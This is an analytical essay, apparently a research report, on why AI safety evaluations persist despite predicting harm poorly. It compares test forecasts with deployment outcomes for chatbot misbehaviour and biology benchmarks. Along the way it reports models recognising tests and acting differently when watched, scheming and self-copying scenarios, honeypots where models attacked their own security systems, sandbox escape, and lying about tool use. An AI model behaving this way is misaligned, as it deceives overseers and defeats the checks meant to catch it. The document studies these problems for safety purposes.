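# Demand for Reassurance and the Persistence of AI Safety Evaluations That Predict Harm Poorly

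## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system whose result informs a decision about whether to continue training it, release it, restrict it or buy it. Developers test their own models, and third-party evaluators, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, also test models or review developers' safety work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests. They also find that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world.

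One of several possible explanations for the heavy use of a weak predictor is that the people who ask for the results mainly want reassurance, and a passing result reassures them whether or not the test is accurate. If so, poor tests could last for years without anyone lying about them.

### How a test result becomes a release decision

Many evaluations check everyday conduct, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI tests its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

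Nobody can stage large-scale harm to test whether a model can cause it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that evaluators instead identify the ways a model could cause harm and design a proxy task for each, which any model capable of the dangerous act should be able to do. They then try to get the model to do the task. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

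Some proxies measure danger much more directly than others. A quiz on laboratory methods is cheap to run but indirect. A more direct measure is uplift, which is how much better people perform with access to a model than people without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that current safety evaluations rarely measure uplift and rely on fixed question sets, outside annotators and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

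Developers connect a test to a decision through a threshold, a level of ability that they have described beforehand and tied to a consequence. Anthropic (2026) calls its rules "if-then" commitments, under which a model that exceeds a certain level of ability must have stricter safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels. A model reaches High in biology when it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity when, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An advisory group within OpenAI makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Outsiders have no settled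 role in this process, and Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

In 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model after internal tests, and would slow its development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments,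 it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, strengthened its safeguards and judged them sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but the argument for release changes from "the model cannot do this" to "the safeguards will stop it," which also has to be tested. OpenAI reports that on one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can pass on either argument, and people take a pass to mean that the evaluators found no unacceptable danger. Developers also revise their rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was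 rewriting its framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

### What a test can and cannot establish

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies two ideas from psychological testing to AI. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Predictive validity is how well a result forecasts the later outcome that people use it to judge. Caban cites a benchmark for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, so the score did not measure skill at booking flights. A test of exploit-writing, by contrast, might measure that skill very well and still forecast badly how many attacks will follow a release, because attacks also depend on who gets access, what other tools they have and how fast defenders repair their software.

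Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous cases that a test flags. A test with 50% sensitivity misses half of them.

Harm also depends on propensity, which is what a model tends to do when left to act, whereas capability is what it is able to do. OpenAI tested Astra for both. It used ExploitBench to measure capability and built honeypots to measure propensity. These were simulated settings in which a model with a very hard hacking task could cheat by attacking the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart explain that misbehavior in a honeypot is evidence of a bad tendency, but good behavior proves less because the model may have recognized the trap,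 which is called evaluation awareness.

Capability tests are lopsided in a similar way. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators haven't found the right way to ask. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a cybersecurity benchmark. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

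*Declare and Justify* lists the assumptions that must hold before a model's failure on a test counts as evidence of safety. For an existing model, evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm and drawn out the model's full ability. Their proxy tasks must also be necessary steps, so that a model unable to do the proxy cannot do the dangerous thing by some other path. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle defend these assumptions where the worry is human misuse, because they then need only be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to defend the assumptions for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that no human considered.

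Some evaluations also support claims about models that do not exist yet. The idea is to watch for precursor capabilities, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when they do. This requires seven assumptions. Three repeat the earlier list: evaluators have covered the future routes to harm, their proxies for the precursors are good, and they have drawn out the precursors fully. The other four are that dangerous abilities cannot arise without the precursors, that the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to take place within it, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a good track record would help support the last assumption, but that none exists.

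They would still run the tests. They propose that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind them, and that regulators halt development where the defense fails, so that evaluations do not create "a false sense of security." But they focus on what evaluators can justify and say little about how often evaluators are wrong. A test that rests on an unproven assumption might still catch nine dangerous models in ten. Measuring the error rate requires comparing test results with outcomes, and how far a pass can be trusted depends heavily on that rate.

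### The arithmetic of a pass

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before any testing, and that 95% of safe models pass. Of 10,000 such models, 500 would be dangerous and 9,500 safe.

| Sensitivity of the test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 9,025 | 5.0% |
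| 50% | 250 | 9,025 | 2.7% |
| 95% | 25 | 9,025 | 0.3% |

A pass multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (share of safe models that pass). Here the starting odds are 1 to 19. Passing a test with 50% sensitivity multiplies them by about 0.53, and passing one with 95% sensitivity multiplies them by about 0.053. Passing the test with 5% sensitivity leaves them unchanged, because that test flags dangerous and safe models at the same rate.

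A pass looks the same on all three tests, and their pass rates are too similar to tell them apart, at 95% for the useless test, about 93% for the middling one and about 90% for the good one. A track record helps only slowly. After 20 models have passed and been released, the chance that none of them was dangerous is about 58% under the middling test and 95% under the good one, so the middling test will more often than not have a spotless record. This assumes that people notice when a released model is dangerous, but such a model may do no visible harm for years.

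Evaluators could publish the sensitivity next to the result if they knew it, but even ordinary margins of error are rarely reported. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Why nobody might pay for accuracy

A company that builds its product on an AI model can point to a pass on a safety evaluation when its clients, insurers or directors ask whether the model is safe. A regulator gets a requirement that officials can write down and check, and a defense if something later goes wrong. The public gets some comfort about a technology it cannot inspect. These benefits are reassurance, which here means what a person or institution gets from a pass apart from information. They come as soon as the model passes, and a test with 50% sensitivity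 provides them as fully as one with 95%.

Making a test more accurate takes money and time, and it raises the chance of an unwelcome result. Buyers would have reason to pay for accuracy if they could tell a good test from a poor one and suffered when a poor one missed a problem. But a pass on a poor test looks the same from outside as a pass on a good one, as the table shows. Bengio and colleagues also point out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to invest in reducing them. So customers, regulators and the public each ask for a test, but none of them pays extra for a better one. An evaluator who spends a year checking a test against real outcomes earns no more than a competitor who doesn't, and weak tests persist because they already do what their buyers need.

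This hypothesis is related to what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls security theater, but it does not require the tests to be useless, only that demand for them hardly depends on how good they are. It should hold most strongly where harms are rare, slow to appear, or suffered by people outside the transaction. By contrast, a bank that would lose its own money in an AI-assisted break-in has a motive to ask how sensitive the test was. A pass also reassures people only as long as they believe in the test, so a harm that was public and easy to trace could quickly make the pass worthless.

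### Other explanations for weak tests

Evaluations that predict harm poorly may persist because nobody knows how to build better ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Anthropic writes of its own work that evaluation science cannot yet provide "dispositive answers." Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too limited to show that the risk is high. Anthropic has an interest in how people read its policies, but this admission is more believable because it is awkward for a developer to make. If immature science is the only reason the evaluations predict poorly, their accuracy should improve as methods do, whoever pays for them.

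Time and money are a separate obstacle. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the biological question and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluations that keep pace with frequent releases, with periodic "deeper dives" to validate them. But companies choose their release dates. If customers cared enough about accuracy to wait for it, companies would lengthen their schedules, so a short schedule may itself result from the demand for reassurance.

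Another possible explanation is that there are no outcomes to check the evaluations against. OpenAI's framework tracks only harms that existing tools could not already cause, and it acknowledges that safeguards may have to address harms "that have never been realized." Nobody can compute the sensitivity of a test for an event that has not happened. This explanation is strong for engineered pandemics but much weaker for misbehavior that turns up daily in millions of conversations, where a developer could compare forecasts with outcomes within weeks.

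The last rival explanation is that developers want their own products to pass. They design many of the tests, run them, interpret the results and sell the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives two reasons why internal evaluations tend to fall short: misaligned incentives and the limits of what developers can foresee about their own systems. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This explanation is the hardest to separate from the reassurance hypothesis, because both are about incentives and they can both be true. If developers' self-interest is the only problem, customers and regulators want accurate tests and aren't getting them, whereas if the demand for reassurance also contributes, they would make little use of an accurate test.

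### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Since every one of these accounts predicts weak tests in heavy use, that pattern cannot decide between them.

The hypothesis would be best supported if demand for a test held up after someone had publicly shown that the test had low validity. Buyers who wanted information would then discount the result, switch to a better test or press for improvement. It would be strong evidence for the hypothesis if they instead treated the result exactly as before, or passed over a better test at a similar price. Continued use alone is weaker evidence, because a mediocre test still carries some information (2.7% is better than 5%) and there may be no substitute.

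The claim would also gain support if nobody carried out validation that was affordable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates problems on which scientists have reached no consensus from those where the right practice is agreed but organizations fail to follow it. If a check is known and cheap, neither immature science nor cost can explain its neglect. The cause could still be either habit or developers' preference not to know. Habit probably explains most of the missing error margins in the benchmark literature, since academics who publish benchmarks are not usually selling passing results.

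A third sign would be that unfavorable results don't change what developers do. If a model fails a test and the developer releases it on the same date, with the same safeguards, and to the same customers as it would have otherwise, the test did not inform the decision. Outsiders can seldom see what the developer would have done otherwise.

The closest thing to an experiment would be a case in which accuracy rises when only the payer or the penalties change, while the science, the budget and the harm stay the same. This would show that a better test was already feasible. It would be evidence against immature science and cost as explanations for poor accuracy, but not against the self-interest of whoever had been paying, so it needs to be read together with evidence about what customers asked for.

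Other findings would count against the hypothesis, most obviously evidence that developers act on unwelcome results. The delay to Astra looks like an example. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes another, in which government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems before release and developers then addressed them. How strongly such cases count against the hypothesis depends on how much the company gave up by acting and on how many unwelcome results never became public.

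The direction of the errors also matters, because a market for passes should produce tests that err toward passing. A test that overstates danger as often as it understates it would be hard to explain as a product of that market. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes errors of both kinds, since agents can excel on a benchmark without having the underlying ability and can also score low because of incidental failures. The *Singapore Consensus* judges that most AI risk evaluations are biased toward underestimating the worst cases. Comparisons should use error rates rather than counts. In the example above, the test with 50% sensitivity raises 475 false alarms and misses only 250 dangerous models, but it passes half of the dangerous models and stops only a twentieth of the safe ones. Even a clear tendency to miss dangers can be unintentional, because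 an evaluator who fails to draw out a model's full ability will understate it.

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be that tests predict harm poorly only where no better method exists. Tests for common, quickly visible harms would then be well validated and tests for rare catastrophes would be poor, and the state of the science and the rarity of the harm would explain both results. If tests are just as poor where harms are common and predictions are easy to check, those two explanations fail, leaving the incentives of the people who sell the tests and the people who ask for them.

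## Chatbot misbehavior: test results checked against deployment

Chatbots misbehave in small ways every day. They report searches they never ran, state guesses as facts, and sometimes write abusive text despite training meant to prevent it. These lapses are common enough that a developer can check its forecasts of them against its own logs.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four GPT-5-series models. The study compared forecasts with outcomes for the last three of those models.

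### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, starts from users' conversations with a released model. The researchers pick one of a user's messages at random, cut the conversation off after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if a user had asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train timetable, GPT-5.4 would get the same request with the same conversation history.

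An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought to list. The researchers then choose categories and write grading instructions for each. Another AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, follows these instructions to check each new reply against each category. If it marks 25 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast for hate is 25 per 100,000. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking grades a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions, and the researchers compare the two rates.

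Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, sexual material or replies that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as false claims to have finished a task. One of these is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search.

The researchers compared replay with two other ways of forecasting. The simpler is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's standard difficult-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the content categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the company currently uses these tests "for system cards and launch decisions."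 A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

In those nine categories, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next on 13 occasions. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult-prompt tests correctly predicted seven (54%), about the same as chance. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

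Three of the six misses by the difficult-prompt tests concerned extremism, meaning praise, propaganda or practical help for extremist causes. Every model got a perfect score on the extremism test, so the test could not pick up the changes that occurred in real use. The rate of extremist replies in real use rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, fell by more than half with GPT-5.2, and rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4. These rates are tiny (2.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1), so chance may explain part of the changes.

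When the difficult-prompt tests detected a change, they got the direction right seven times out of ten. Two of the three errors predicted more help with violent wrongdoing when the real rate fell. The third predicted less sexual content when the rate rose, and replay also predicted a decrease. Apart from the perfect scores on extremism, the errors were not clearly skewed toward underestimating harm.

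The more likely fault is in how OpenAI chooses the prompts. It collects prompts that earlier models handled badly, so the tests show whether a new model has improved on old failures but may miss areas where it has become worse. The tests predict poorly partly because OpenAI designed them as stress tests rather than forecasts. OpenAI warns in its system cards that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, but it has used the tests to decide on launches.

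Replay also gives a rate. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4. To get rates from the difficult-prompt tests, Williams and colleagues had to fit a line through the scores and real rates of only three earlier models.

| Behavior (incidents per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, difficult-prompt estimate | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | no test | 127.2 | 322.3 |
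| Lying about tools | 65.0 | no test | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | no test | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | no test | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Replay's best result was for lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Over the 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 categories for three models), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. OpenAI puts the typical error at a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some misbehaviors are always hundreds of times more common than others, so anyone who knew last year's rates could produce a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model.

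Williams and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which they had registered publicly. For a forecast rate p, and K incidents among N replies, the penalty per reply is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N, which is lowest when p equals the observed rate. Replay did no better overall than assuming no change. Its penalty was lower in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly higher on average. Replay forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common. Without that category, replay would have had the lower average penalty, so results from only 20 categories are weak evidence of which method forecasts better.

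Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2, so assuming no change predicted them well. Replay was more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Those are the categories that matter for a release decision, since assuming no change can never predict an increase in misbehavior. But replay also missed a problem in its worst error, predicting a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They calculate that perfectly imitating the live product would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. They also concede that errors of this size limit how far people can rely on the method in its current form.

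The timing of the forecasts weakens the result a little. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release it improved the method, and it filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before it looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The revised ones beat the difficult-prompt tests comfortably until the team found a mistake that had made those tests look worse than they were. After the correction, the advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the paper warns against treating it as confirmed.

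The same AI model labels the replies before and after release, so any kind of deception it can't detect would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study also counted bad replies without measuring whether they harmed users. Most of the categories are fairly mild, and even the serious ones, such as sexual content involving minors, turn up often enough to count. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, which rules out forecasting the rare catastrophes that dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to prevent.

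### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether public conversations could be used instead (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026). They used WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the real rates in deployment.

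The forecasts were rougher but still informative. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65, and they were off by a factor of about three on average. In the main study, forecasts based on WildChat identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the honesty categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

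Errors from using WildChat were about 37 times larger in six categories than in the rest. Sheahan and Carroll linked these six to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which a model could falsely claim to have finished a long task. Companies increasingly sell models for agentic work, where an outside auditor using public data would be least accurate.

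Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favored other OpenAI models, although an older OpenAI judge produced almost the same ranking. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations designed to bring out severe misbehavior, the two rankings nearly matched. This may mean that ordinary chats provide evidence about severe misbehavior too, or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults.

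### Models that recognize a test

Replay also has the advantage of using real conversations. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can spoil a test of conduct because the model may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness by showing GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labeled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py."

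A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. It appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from tests designed to catch scheming or cheating, and in 0.12% of real conversations. A monitoring model also classified this reasoning as influencing decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

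OpenAI takes its difficult prompts from real conversations, so evaluation awareness does not explain why tests using them predicted so poorly. Evaluation awareness matters more for invented scenarios. Fortune (2025) reported that about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included text from the model suggesting that it was being tested. Anthropic said this did not undermine its judgment that the model was safe, but called it an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

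Replay may be losing some of its advantage as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the improvement does not seem to depend on test awareness.

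Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, was more cautious after testing a near-final version of Astra for three days. At the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo's view was that, with so much awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The developer included this view in the system card, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only reassurance.

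Models can also behave differently depending on who is asking. In a study published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models identical tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities outside the field, and invented employees of AI companies or members of the public. With famous AI researchers, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would, and it graded other answers slightly more harshly. The shifts were largest with AI safety researchers. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious.

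These effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in them. They may still matter to an auditor whose name a model recognizes, or whose tests use invented people and companies that no model would take for important ones. The effects are also becoming harder to see in models' reasoning records. Among 24 models from six families, earlier ones such as GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in as many as 64% of these records. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned either the user or a test in fewer than 2%, yet their behavior still shifted. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told the journalist Jacek Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

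### Tests that evaluators can check only against other tests

There is no deployment record for graver behavior, so evaluators have to check one test against another. Apollo Research did this with its own early-warning tests for scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. By May 2024 it had built tests of two abilities that a scheming model should need, reasoning about itself and keeping track of what someone else knows. OpenAI included the results in its safety report on GPT-4o. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model finds that its assigned goal conflicts with its developers' wishes and may deceive them or try to copy itself elsewhere.

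For *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research ran both sets of tests on 22 models, 100 times per test. Each test came in easy, medium and hard versions, with different numbers of hints. In one early-warning task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter blocked. In the easy version, the model learned about the filter and where to find the list of forbidden words, while the hard version gave no hint.

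Apollo looked for a warning line, a score on the early-warning tests below which no model did well on the scheming tests. Some lines worked, but most of those were so undemanding that they were almost certain to work. The easy versions of the early-warning tests had some predictive value, but the hard ones were useless or misleading because solving them required a single odd insight that even very capable models missed. A developer could have seen a model score zero on the hard tests and concluded that scheming was a long way off. Apollo called this reliability "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes use and advised evaluators to test for the dangerous ability directly where they can.

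Barnett and Thiergart listed the assumption that a dangerous ability will not arrive before its precursors show up in tests, and here that assumption failed. The evidence is limited, as Apollo says. The scheming tests measure willingness as well as ability, and neither set of tests measures real-world harm. Still, Apollo earns its reputation by evaluating models, and it published a finding that its own tests had performed badly. That doesn't fit the simple view that evaluators have no reason to check their work.

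It is unclear what some tests even measure. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether scores on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, reflect a single trait, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the leaderboard's prompt sets seemed suited to measuring this trait. On three of them, the 81 models had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, too high to tell most of the models apart.

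The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%. Its prompts include direct harmful requests, harmful requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models in which an AI model's chance of passing depends on its level of some trait and the prompt's difficulty. They then hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best version with one trait had an error score of 0.322, and a version with a separate trait for each kind of prompt scored 0.258 (lower is better, and guessing 50% every time would give 0.69). Copyright prompts differed most clearly from the rest, probably because reproducing a song lyric depends on what a model has memorized as well as whether it refuses. Two models with the same HarmBench score can therefore handle dangerous requests quite differently.

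The audit covers one release of one leaderboard, and its scores came from AI judges. Still, it shows that outsiders can run this kind of check with few resources, since they need only the published results.

The tests behind the most alarming findings have weaknesses too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of traits that might let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three reviewers rated how well each study measured its trait, covered the whole trait, and applied to real use. No study got a high rating for applying to real use. Most of the findings pointed toward danger, but Uuk and colleagues judged the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible" because of weaknesses in the tests. They add that fully realistic tests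 of the most dangerous traits might be irresponsible to run. If so, those tests are weak more because of the danger of what they study than because of anyone's incentives.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives one reason why test results may not carry over to deployment. Many tests describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do, such as whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. An agent at work would have to piece that situation together from emails, files and chat messages, some of them irrelevant, and it could act instead of choosing an answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that only experiments can settle how far answers and actions diverge.

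### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with a problem its tests had missed. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

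According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems.

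Despite an uneasy feeling about the update, OpenAI released it because users had responded well in trials. It later called the decision "the wrong call." The trials were a particularly poor guide here because people tend to like a flattering model. OpenAI thinks the training had a similar flaw, since it rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up.

OpenAI produced those passing results for its own decision, not because a customer or regulator had demanded them, and still gave them more weight than a warning that turned out to be right. It may have done so out of self-interest or ordinary trust in numbers, and the account doesn't show which. Its response was quick and involved enough sacrifice to count as evidence that OpenAI acts on bad news once the harm is public. It withdrew the update within days, promised to add sycophancy tests, and committed to blocking future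 releases over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good.

### A better test from the developer itself

A year later, OpenAI's researchers built a better forecasting method, tested it against the company's standard tests and published the result, including the errors that had made their method look better than it was. This work suggests that someone had a reason to pay for accuracy, and it weakens the idea that developers always prefer not to know.

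Immature science explains part of the delay, because replay depends on AI graders good enough to read hundreds of thousands of conversations, and those are recent. But checking whether the difficult-prompt tests predicted behavior in deployment required only those graders, old test scores and logs that OpenAI already had. The company used such tests for releases throughout the GPT-5 series before it published a comparison with real use.

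The GPT-4o episode suggests why this work was done first on chatbot misbehavior. Users notice a misbehaving chatbot within days and know whose product it is, so a developer that relies on a bad forecast soon suffers for it. Under the reassurance hypothesis, people should care about accuracy in that situation. Even so, replay did not immediately displace the difficult-prompt tests. OpenAI still described those tests in June 2026 as part of its launch decisions, and Astra's system card in September opened its safety results with them. The company has a fair reason to keep them, since replay misses rare and severe failures.

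Williams and colleagues want developers to publish forecasts in their system cards and later report whether they came true. Buyers could then compare companies by how often their forecasts were right. OpenAI says it built the method for technical reasons: its tests covered too little, used unrepresentative prompts, and might be recognized as tests. It does not mention any customer or regulator who asked for something better.

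## Biological risk: benchmark scores checked in a laboratory

OpenAI checked forecasts of chatbot misbehavior against outcomes, but biological attacks are far too rare for that. Evaluators can still compare results on the usual tests, which are written questions about biology, with whether a model helps untrained people get experiments to work, an outcome closer to the harm. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind, and AI helped much less than most experts had expected.

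### What the benchmarks ask

The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the leading biology benchmarks, tests troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask a colleague or an AI model. Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

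Some tests require more than multiple-choice answers. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant something essential was missing. AISI then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scoring.

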